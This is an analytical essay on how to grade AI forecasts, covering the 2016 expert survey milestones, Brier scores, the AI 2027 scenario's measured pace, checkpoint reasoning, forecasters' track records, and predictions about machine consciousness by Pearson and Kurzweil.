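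Levermore compared the experts' forecasts with a random reshuffling of them, which scored 0.31, and took the difference as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. He tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The experts had some sense of which milestones would be met sooner, since half of the eight milestones they gave a probability of 50% or more had been met, compared with a quarter of the rest. But a forecaster without that sense could almost match their score by avoiding low probabilities such as 10%.

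The score also barely tests the experts' long-range forecasts. The four milestones with median dates 20 or more years away contributed 0.04 to the total of 6.80, and would have contributed the same amount if the experts had expected them to be 200 years away.

### One disputed milestone

Levermore's score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 after readers questioned some of his judgements and he reversed two. He had counted the milestone of beating the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft 2 as met, but decided that an AI had beaten many professionals without reliably beating the very best. He had counted the milestone of explaining a machine's moves in a game as not met, but changed his mind partly because ChatGPT explained its own moves well when he played Scrabble against it.

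The number of milestones met stayed at 10. The StarCraft reversal did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The entire change came from the milestone on explaining moves. The experts had given it a 10% probability, so changing its judgement from unmet to met raised its score from 0.01 to 0.81 and the average over 32 milestones by 0.025.

It is also debatable, because the survey required an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman". A fluent explanation might pass even if it had nothing to do with why the machine made the move.

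Levermore was 90% confident that the true number of milestones met was between 7 and 15. If all the doubtful cases were milestones given a 10% chance, the Brier score could range from 0.14 to 0.34. A score of 0.14 would be very good, while 0.34 would be slightly worse than the 0.33 that Levermore gives for random guessing. Uncertainty about which milestones had been met was therefore large enough to change the verdict on the forecasts.

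### Six too early and six too late

The writer Scott Alexander graded the same survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023. He compared the year by which the experts gave a milestone a 50% chance of happening with the year it happened. He counted six milestones that the experts had expected too early and six too late, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling".

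Levermore looked at the probability the experts had given to one date, while Alexander checked whether each milestone was reached before or after their median date. Alexander's method ignores how confident a forecast was. It also requires a date for each achievement, which he admits is hard and subjective. The two disagreed about only one outcome, high-school history essays, which Levermore had marked in February as not met and Alexander counted as achieved in 2023, exactly the median year.

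Alexander's even split is less reassuring than it looks because all six milestones that came sooner than expected had a median date of 2026, which was still in the future when he graded them. This part of the comparison therefore had the same bias toward early arrivals that Lehmann found on Metaculus.

Grouping the milestones by median date, however, shows that the experts were somewhat too optimistic about the tasks they thought were closest. On Alexander's dates, 11 milestones had medians no later than 2023, so five or six should have arrived by their median. Only two did: winning at poker and writing the essay. Three more came up to a year late, and the other six still hadn't happened. The experts may also have been too pessimistic about some tasks they placed ten years away, mostly those involving language or code.

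### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost identical questions (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). This time the milestone forecasts were much worse. Alexander found nine milestones that came earlier than the experts' medians and none that came later. No milestone could have been late yet, because the earliest median in the new survey was 2024 and he was writing in 2023.

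Alexander's other evidence is stronger. The experts had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. AI had already reached some of them before the 2022 survey. An AI called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the experts expected a machine able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that, according to the judges Alexander relied on, ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

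Alexander suspects that many experts pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. The median shift in their predicted dates between the 2016 and 2022 surveys was three years later. It would have been six years if they did this consistently, and zero if they were forecasting fixed dates and had learned nothing new. If Alexander is right, the experts in 2016 did well partly because their usual "five to ten years" happened to match what followed. Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the shift could also come from the change in respondents.

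### The ten-year dates arrive

By mid-2026, ten years after the first survey, the experts' median dates for 28 of the 32 milestones had passed. For fifteen of those 28, the median forecast was exactly ten years. A median date gives each milestone an even chance of being met by then, so about seven or eight of the fifteen should have been met by now. Six already had been when Levermore and Alexander graded the list. The experts' ten-year dates will look about right if one or two of the other nine have become feasible since 2023, and much too late if most of them have. The nine include reading aloud like a voice actor, producing a convincing new Taylor Swift song, assembling any Lego set, and beating the fastest runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot.

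The other half of the survey can now be checked too. Levermore left out the researchers who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, because none of those dates had arrived. Their median ten-year probabilities add up to about 13 milestones. The medians of the group who named years imply about 18 over the same period, assuming straight lines between the stated points. Levermore's ten milestones plus the essay make 11 met so far, which is two short of the first forecast and seven short of the second. The experts could therefore be right or badly wrong depending on how they were asked. The full ten-year check is not due until mid-2027, because Levermore allows a year for the lab to do the work.

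The 2016 forecasts now look weakest in mathematics. The experts' two latest median dates were 2051, for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and 2066, for routinely proving theorems worthy of top journals. They gave the Putnam milestone only a 10% chance of being reached by 2031. In 2025, an AI reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is a different contest, and a gold medal doesn't require beating everyone, but the result makes 2051 look far too late.

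The theorem milestone is harder to judge. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), which reports a survey of young mathematicians, notes that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, was announced in September 2026. Even a correct solution would not meet the milestone by itself, because the machine must come up with publishable theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously". If a machine did so soon, it would be about 40 years earlier than the experts' median forecast but close to 2026, the year by which they gave the milestone a 10% chance.

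The 2023 conclusion about the overall pace therefore still holds if only a few of the remaining milestones have been met. Later rounds of the survey added more forecasts to check. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave at least a 50% chance by 2028 to each of two milestones, AI building a payment-processing website from scratch and AI downloading and fine-tuning a language model on its own.

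### Forecasts for a single year

Short forecasts with a common deadline avoid most of these problems. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop in 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X. They expected very fast progress, and half thought machines would surpass people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
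|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
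| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although some forecasters had more help than the table shows. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. A rise to 40% is much easier to foresee from 24% than from 2%. Forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was out of date, and public concern rose much less than forecasters expected.

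The same survey asked four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The answer to three of them was yes, and the median forecasts had been 60%, 30% and 65%. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much. Nobody could grade the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

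People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on one-year forecasts, so their records gave no reason to prefer either group's date. Some forecasters expect human-level AI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, so rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't prove them wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's April and May 2026 survey.

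This is a warning sign about pending predictions, but it may partly reflect the same bias toward early arrivals. A forecast that is too low can be proven wrong as soon as the benchmark's best score passes it, but one that is too high cannot be proven wrong until the deadline. The final results on all questions with the same deadline would show whether the panel is too cautious.

### A median that keeps moving

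The survey's best-known forecast is for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The milestones settled so far are nearer and much easier to define, so accurate forecasts of them are only indirect evidence that the HLMI forecast is accurate.

AI Impacts has now asked about HLMI in four rounds. It published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio compares the dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026, "It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"). The table also includes dates from a second question, about when machines could do every occupation.

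| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Some of these dates depend on the analysis. The simple median answer to the main HLMI question in 2016 was 40 years, or 2056, while the averaged curves gave 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2060 rather than 2059 for the 2022 round. The researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

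The median date for HLMI has moved from 2061 to 2042, but that 19-year change doesn't measure the 2016 experts' error, because the later date is another forecast, largely from other people. HLMI could still arrive in 2061, in which case the 2016 median would be exact and each revision would have made the forecast less accurate. If it arrives in 2035, the revisions will have been improvements, but all four medians will have been too late.

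Only a small part of the 2016 forecast can be checked so far. On average, the experts gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, and it had not arrived by the end of 2025. This hardly counts against them, since they had given a 90% chance that it would not arrive by then.

All three revisions moved the HLMI date closer, by 2, 12 and 5 years. If the same people had kept revising in one direction, that would suggest they were reacting too slowly to the news, but the respondents changed between surveys, which makes this harder to tell. According to Portfolio, people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample.

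The two questions also make it unclear which forecast to grade. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date in the last column should never be later than the HLMI date, but in the latest round it is 56 years later. If HLMI arrives in 2045, that round's HLMI median will have been three years too early and its occupation median 53 years too late.

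## Indirect evidence about a forecast that is still open

The AI researchers' latest median date for high-level machine intelligence is 2042, so it may take another 16 years to find out how good that forecast was. Until then, people can check whether earlier steps towards the milestone are happening on time, whether the same forecaster has been right about nearer events, or how similar predictions turned out. These checks can be useful evidence, but only if their results correlate with the accuracy of the long-range forecast, and usually nobody has tested that.

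### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story of how AI might develop. In the story, AI takes over nearly all of a leading company's programming in early 2027. It then speeds up research on its successors so much that within about a year AI is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every mental task. The story also gives dated figures for the period before that, which are checkpoints, or observable steps that a long-range forecast implies will come before its milestone.

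*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared 15 of these figures with what had happened. It expressed each comparison as a "pace of progress", which is 1 if real progress was as fast as in the story and 0.5 if it was half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation gives one such figure. It was $300 billion when the story came out, and the story had the leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, which took about six months instead of two, or a pace of one third. For a test score, it is easier to compare the gains. In the story, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or a pace of about 0.2. The story's revenue figure was slightly too low, at a yearly rate of $18 billion when the actual rate was about $20 billion.

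The group averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories. Versions of this calculation gave 58% to 66%, and the headline figure is roughly 65%. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and it thinks most of the uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. An older forecast supports that choice. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines was close on spending and the price of computing, but its figure for algorithmic improvement was 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%.

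The newsletter Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mainly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. "Uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, reached only 17% of what the story predicted. The objection is serious because uplift drives everything the story describes in 2027. However, the AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so part of the shortfall comes from the story's starting point being too high rather than from slow progress.

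A pace below 1 does not show that the authors' forecasts were too fast. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median was already later than 2027 when the story was published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Alexander, who helped write the story, describes the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which would mean its authors saw about a four-in-five chance that reality would be slower.

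Other checks of the story have produced different results. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and estimated that reality was about one month behind the story. This delay matters because taking six months to cover five months of the story is a pace of 83%.

In August 2025, the forum user tdko reached a much harsher verdict in *tdko's Shortform*, using METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, while one curve on AI 2027's chart reached four hours by the end of the year. tdko called the gap strong evidence against the forecasting model behind the curve. AI 2027's authors later found that they had drawn this curve wrongly. Progress ran at 66% of the pace of the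 published curve but 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from their model. The correction may be honest, but it came after some of the results were in, and a grader still has to decide whether to score the published curve or the one the authors intended.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace from 65% to 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Some of the rise may have come from dropping expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which real progress had fallen far short of. None of these averages covers the story's unquantified claims. The group thought most of those for 2025 were on pace, but considered the mid-2026 part, in which China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, more of a miss.

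### Turning a pace into a date

At a pace of 65%, 24 months of the story take

24 / 0.65 = 37 months

so an event that the story places in April 2027 would happen around May 2028. The authors use the same method. In a footnote to the August update, the AI Futures Project counts from April 2025 and divides by the pace. For coding automation at the start of 2027 and a pace of 75%, this gives

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 = 2027.6

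or mid-2027. The next table applies the formula to several of the estimates.

| Pace | Coding automation (start of 2027 in the story) | Superintelligence (end of 2027 in the story) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The second row matches the published dates for 65%. The authors then adjusted these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future.

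If real progress stays at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, dividing the scenario's timeline by that fraction gives the real timeline. But progress in the scenario accelerates as AI takes over more of the research, and figures from 2025 can hardly show whether real progress will accelerate in the same way, because AI was contributing little at the time.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that people add h units of progress a month, and that AI adds a fraction a of all the progress made so far. Reaching 100 units then takes

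(1/a) × ln(1 + 100a/h) months

With h = 1 and a = 0.10, this comes to 24 months, which can represent the story's timeline. If people actually add only 0.65 units a month, the result depends on how much AI adds.

| AI's monthly contribution, as a share of progress so far | Months to reach 100 units |
|---|---|
| 10%, as in the story | 28 |
| 6.5% | 37 |
| 3% | 58 |

Simple division is right only in the middle row, where AI's contribution and the people's both fall short by 35%. In the first row, real progress is exactly 65% of the story's on any given date, yet it finishes only four months late because the last 35 units take under four months in the story. After one month, progress in all three versions is between 63% and 65% of the story's, so an early check could barely distinguish them, although their arrival dates differ by two and a half years.

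Something like this may have happened in 2026. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the story's speed. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the story. The two figures measure different things, so both can be right, but the acceleration has more influence on when the story's 2027 events would happen.

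The November figure is also less certain. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue for one jump and no lasting acceleration. The evidence against that view comes from unreleased models.

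Forecasters who share the same checkpoints can still disagree by years. Lifland and colleagues report that in August the three authors' median dates for an automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Zvi notes that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

### When checkpoints mislead

A checkpoint is good evidence about a milestone only if reaching it is much more likely when the milestone is coming on time than when it isn't. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 50% chance of meeting its deadline. They think that a certain benchmark score will arrive by next year with a probability of 80% if the milestone is on schedule, and 60% if it is not. If the score arrives, their 50% should become

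(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%

The change is small because the score would probably have arrived anyway. If the score does not arrive, the 50% should fall to 33%. A forecaster who chooses easy checkpoints can therefore pass nearly all of them without giving anyone much reason to believe the main forecast.

Benchmark scores can also rise without the ability they are supposed to measure. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018, language models scored better than humans on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. Anyone who had used that test to judge how soon machines could do an office worker's reading would have thought it would be soon.

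The result of a single test can depend on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% success, a record. For 80% success, the estimate was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. These estimates would suggest considerable progress toward a forecast of AI that can attempt long jobs, but little toward a forecast of AI that people can leave alone with the work.

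Progress may also be fastest on the kinds of task that companies train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of the four measures it examined, which was built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. If the forecast milestone requires work under unfamiliar conditions, this measure might be better evidence of progress toward it than the others.

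Some forecasters publish a date but no intermediate milestones, so outsiders have to supply them. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this prediction so that it could be proved wrong, describes what would need to happen first, and concludes that the prediction is unlikely to come true. But missing these milestones would be evidence only against the path that Redwood thinks is necessary, and Anthropic might expect a different one.

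### "On track" and "too early to grade"

Reviews of two other well-known scenarios give verdicts on individual predictions instead of measuring how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. Kokotajlo wrote the first scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) took 35 predictions from the scenario's sections on 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
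|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The totals here are sums of the yearly figures because the review's own total row contains two addition errors. The reviewer rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Every wrong prediction was rated at least 3. Difficulty ratings make it harder to build a good record from safe predictions, but the reviewer spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. A language model that the reviewer tried as a grader did worse, and even graded a prediction it had dated 2030.

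All 35 predictions were about years that had already ended. Some of the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", are about years that are not over. One scorecard from mid-2026 rates three of the essay's claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Two of the three claims on track are about investment and computing power. The claims without a verdict include AGI by 2027, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence, which are the main reasons people argue about the essay.

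"On track" is a vague grade for a pending prediction. It combines a fact about progress so far with a forecast that the progress will continue, and it leaves out how far progress is ahead of or behind the prediction. If progress is at 65% of the predicted pace, one grader might call the prediction on track and another might call it failing.

The scorecard states in advance what would change its grades, which makes them easier to check. It gives a grade of "wrong" to the claim that openly available models would fade, because those models trail the best proprietary ones by only about three to six months. If the gap exceeds 18 months for two generations of models in a row, the grade will return to "open". Someone who takes the claim to mean only that the very best models will stay proprietary could still call it correct.

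### Whether a short-range record carries over

Astral Codex Ten uses the success of Kokotajlo's What 2026 Looks Like as a reason to take AI 2027 seriously. This assumes that whatever made him right about 2022 will also help him with 2027. His record partly supports this, but the share of predictions he got right fell from 78% to 44% in three years. In addition, What 2026 Looks Like mostly extends trends that already existed in 2021, while AI 2027 extends existing trends for about two years and then describes AI that rapidly improves itself, which no forecaster has a record of predicting.

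Testing the assumption requires people whose short-range and long-range forecasts have both been settled, and there are very few of them. Tetlock's old questions about borders and nuclear weapons provide some, because his experts gave separate probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at forecasting borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the time range grew on topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

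So short-range skill accompanied long-range skill in this case, but the comparison covers only two subjects, which the researchers chose because they change slowly. The specialists' lead also depended on a few events. The researchers calculated that it would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and that a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a newer set of forecasts. In 2022, it ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast both near-term events and the risk of human extinction by 2100. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and most of the others were experts on particular risks. In 2025, the institute scored the near-term questions that had settled. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI achieved by the middle of that year:

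| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But one general improvement in language models could have produced all four results, so they are not four separate tests. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

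The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and how large they thought the long-run risks were, so that accuracy gave no reason to side with either the worried or the unworried. Short-range accuracy may still help predict long-range accuracy, but nobody can test that with these forecasts until many more of the long-range questions have settled.

A short-range record can even suggest a correction in the wrong direction. AI 2027 predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, but if METR's estimate is right, the model its authors published in August 2026 was much too slow, and slowing it further to correct for the 2025 error would have made it worse. A forecaster at METR also underestimated progress in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains why it had become implausible by February that AI agents would still fail half the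 time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 had by then solved 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time.

### What happened to similar predictions

If a forecaster has no record and has published no checkpoints, we can still look at how other people's predictions of the same thing turned out. This assumes that new predictions have the same errors as old ones. Armstrong and Sotala argued that they probably do, because the 15 predictions in their database that had failed by 2012 looked much like the 80 that were still open.

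To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. He used the dates unchanged even when people had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one. Armstrong and Sotala then found that 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others (39%). The failed predictions showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

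AI Impacts later found a mistake in the comparison of experts with non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The 62 "expert" predictions were those labeled "expert authority" in the database, but that label described how someone had arrived at a date, not who they were. An AI researcher who used a model instead of intuition could therefore be counted as a non-expert. As a result, the comparison did not support the paper's claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions.

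The comparison with failed predictions does not need that label, but it has two other problems. With only 15 cases and a true share of 34%, the number in the 16-to-25-year range would usually fall anywhere from two to eight by chance alone, so a large difference between the groups could easily go unnoticed. The failed group also overrepresents predictions of short waits. A 1990 prediction that AI would take 50 years could not have failed by 2012, however bad the reasoning behind it was.

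It is also tempting to treat the 15 failures as 15 trials. A standard formula for estimating a chance from a run of failures, known as the rule of succession, would then give the next prediction a probability of

(0 + 1) / (15 + 2) = 6%

But all 15 failed for the same reason: nobody had built a human-level AI by 2012. If a lab had built one that year, all 80 open predictions would have come true, provided their dates are read as deadlines. The failures are good evidence that people have often named dates that were too early, but much weaker evidence about any particular later date.

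A count of past failures also leaves out how good each forecaster's reasons were. Anyone who judged Kurzweil's chess forecast by the failure of Simon and Newell's would have expected it to fail too, but it came true on time.

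## Machine consciousness: a milestone without an agreed test

All of these checks work only if someone can eventually tell whether the milestone has happened, which may never be possible for machine consciousness. Most forecasters use "conscious" to mean having subjective experience, such as what a person feels when tasting coffee or stubbing a toe. Scientists can observe what a machine does, but they have not agreed on a way to find out whether it experiences anything.

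### Ian Pearson's conscious computers

Ian Pearson, who ran the futurology unit at the telecoms company BT, made predictions about conscious computers over more than ten years. In February 2005 he said that BT was looking at the idea of making them, and that computers as smart as people were possible "any time after 2015", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Inside the future* (2005). By May he was giving 2020 as the date for a conscious computer. In 2016 he told Business Insider that computers could very feasibly become conscious by 2025, or perhaps sooner. He said of Google's DeepMind that "by 2020, it's possible their computer could be superhuman and could be conscious".

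Both years are over, but the word "could" makes it hard to mark Pearson wrong. If he meant only that nothing ruled out a conscious computer, no outcome could contradict him. If he meant a small chance, such as 5%, even proof that no computer was conscious would hardly count against him. An interview he gave to promote *Terminator Genisys* suggests one of these weaker meanings. In Trusted Reviews' *Robots could dominate humanity by 2025, says futurist*, he told people who called a conscious computer within ten years impossible that it was "obviously possible".

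Some people who repeated Pearson's forecast made it firmer. BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* (2005) kept his "could", but Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* (2005), published the same day, reported that he thought "we'll see" conscious computers by 2020. A page at Elon University has him projecting that robots "will be fully conscious" by then. A grader who started from that page would judge a bolder prediction than the one in Pearson's own quoted words.

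The forecast of a conscious and superhuman computer by 2020 can be judged wrong without a test for consciousness, because no computer that year was superhuman in any general sense. By the end of 2025, comparing AI with people had become harder, because it could beat most people at competition mathematics but still failed at a lot of ordinary work.

In June 2009 a letter to Times Higher Education disputed Pearson's 2020 date. The writer argued that the central problem was getting machines to understand what language means in the real world, and that nobody was treating this as urgent. Language models have since made a great deal of progress on it. That progress would make Pearson's forecast look better than it did in 2009 if understanding language were the main obstacle to consciousness, but the letter was about intelligence, and a machine might handle language perfectly without feeling anything.

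### The 85% claim

Trusted Reviews credits Pearson with a "proven track record" of over 85% accuracy ten years ahead. My Modern Met's *Futurologist Predicts Human Immortality Might Be Closer Than You Think* gives 85% at "10-15 years ahead", which is a different claim. Neither outlet lists the predictions, says who graded them or explains what counted as right.

Without a list of Pearson's predictions, nobody can tell whether 85% means 17 out of 20 or 850 out of 1,000, or whether he left out the ones that were still pending. Kurzweil did publish the predictions he graded, which allowed Luu's *futurist predictions* to dispute his score of 86% and give him 7%. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines grades his own team's forecasts for 2025 as 66% correct, 22% "essentially correct" and 12% partly right or wrong. He appears to have graded them more than ten years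 before 2025, so some of the grades must have been provisional.

*2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), which Pearson co-edited, provides a rough check on the 85%. It gives date ranges for hundreds of developments. Its section on artificial intelligence and artificial life has 12 entries for 2011–2015, about ten years ahead. Two failures among the 12 would lower the success rate to 83%, and at least three entries clearly failed. By the end of 2015, the highest-earning celebrity was not synthetic, nor were a quarter of television celebrities, and nobody had assembled a multi-celled organism from scratch.

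That doesn't refute the 85% figure, because Pearson may have calculated it from other predictions. The timeline also has easier entries, such as the world's population reaching 7 billion and India's reaching 1.2 billion between 2008 and 2012, and both happened. A forecaster's percentage depends heavily on how many easy and hard entries are on the list. Neild and Pearson also wrote about their entries, "We are just saying they are possible." If an entry means only that something is possible, an accuracy rate for the list has no clear meaning.

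The Business Insider interview contains some more specific predictions. Pearson expected drones to be delivering packages to hospitals by 2018, and a company was already flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda by the end of 2016. He expected a short Hyperloop, a very fast train in a tube, to be carrying people between two cities within five or six years, but none was. He also said that anyone with a smartphone in 2025 would be laughed at. Three predictions are far too few to estimate a success rate, but these were specific enough that they could be proved wrong, unlike his prediction about consciousness.

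### Kurzweil's claim about belief

Kurzweil handled the problem differently. In the 2029 timeline entry of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he wrote, "Machines claim to be conscious. These claims are largely accepted."

Both sentences are about things people can observe, so a survey would be enough to grade the prediction without solving the problem of consciousness. The prediction could come true or fail whether or not any machine feels anything.

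The grader would still have to decide what counts as a machine saying that it is conscious. A language model will say so if a user asks it to play a conscious character, which seems too easy. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 people with relevant expertise, asked about a stricter version. The question was whether at least 10,000 "digital minds", meaning computer systems with subjective experience, would "consistently and proactively" say that they had good or bad experiences. The median answer was an 88% chance within ten years of the first digital mind. However, some participants pointed out that companies currently train their models not to make such claims, to avoid controversy or regulation. The first sentence of Kurzweil's prediction could therefore be graded false because of a business decision.

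The phrase "largely accepted" is vaguer. In 2022 a Google engineer said that a language model had developed subjective experience, but most people have not accepted the idea. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that any AI system had subjective experience at the time. Opinion would have to change a great deal for the idea to be largely accepted by 2029.

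The wording of the survey question could also decide whether most people with an opinion count as believers or sceptics. Caviola and Saad cite one study in which 25% of people thought AI could one day have "real feelings" and 44% thought it impossible. In another, which asked about "sentience", 38% thought it possible and 24% impossible. Someone who wants to grade Kurzweil fairly in 2029 should choose the question, the population and the pass mark now, before anyone knows which choice would help him.

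### What people now expect

Dreksler and colleagues also surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The table compares their median answers with those of the US public and of Caviola and Saad's participants, who answered in February and March 2025.

| Chance that a conscious machine exists | Caviola and Saad's participants | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
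| In May 2024 | Not asked | 1% | 5% |
| By 2025 | 4.5% | Not asked | Not asked |
| By 2030 | 20% | Not asked | Not asked |
| By 2034 | Not asked | 25% | 30% |
| By 2040 | 40% | Not asked | Not asked |
| By 2050 | 50% | Not asked | Not asked |
| By 2100 | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 27% | 10% | 25% |

The participants gave a 73% chance that someone will create a digital mind at some point, which leaves the 27% chance that no one ever will. They gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle.

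The groups were not forecasting quite the same thing, even though their columns look alike. Caviola and Saad counted any computer system, including a simulated brain, but only if it could be benefited or harmed at least about as much as a typical human. Dreksler and colleagues counted only AI systems, but included those with any amount of experience. Researchers also disagreed widely, which the median answers don't show. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that a conscious system existed in 2024, but the average was 12% because a minority thought it quite likely.

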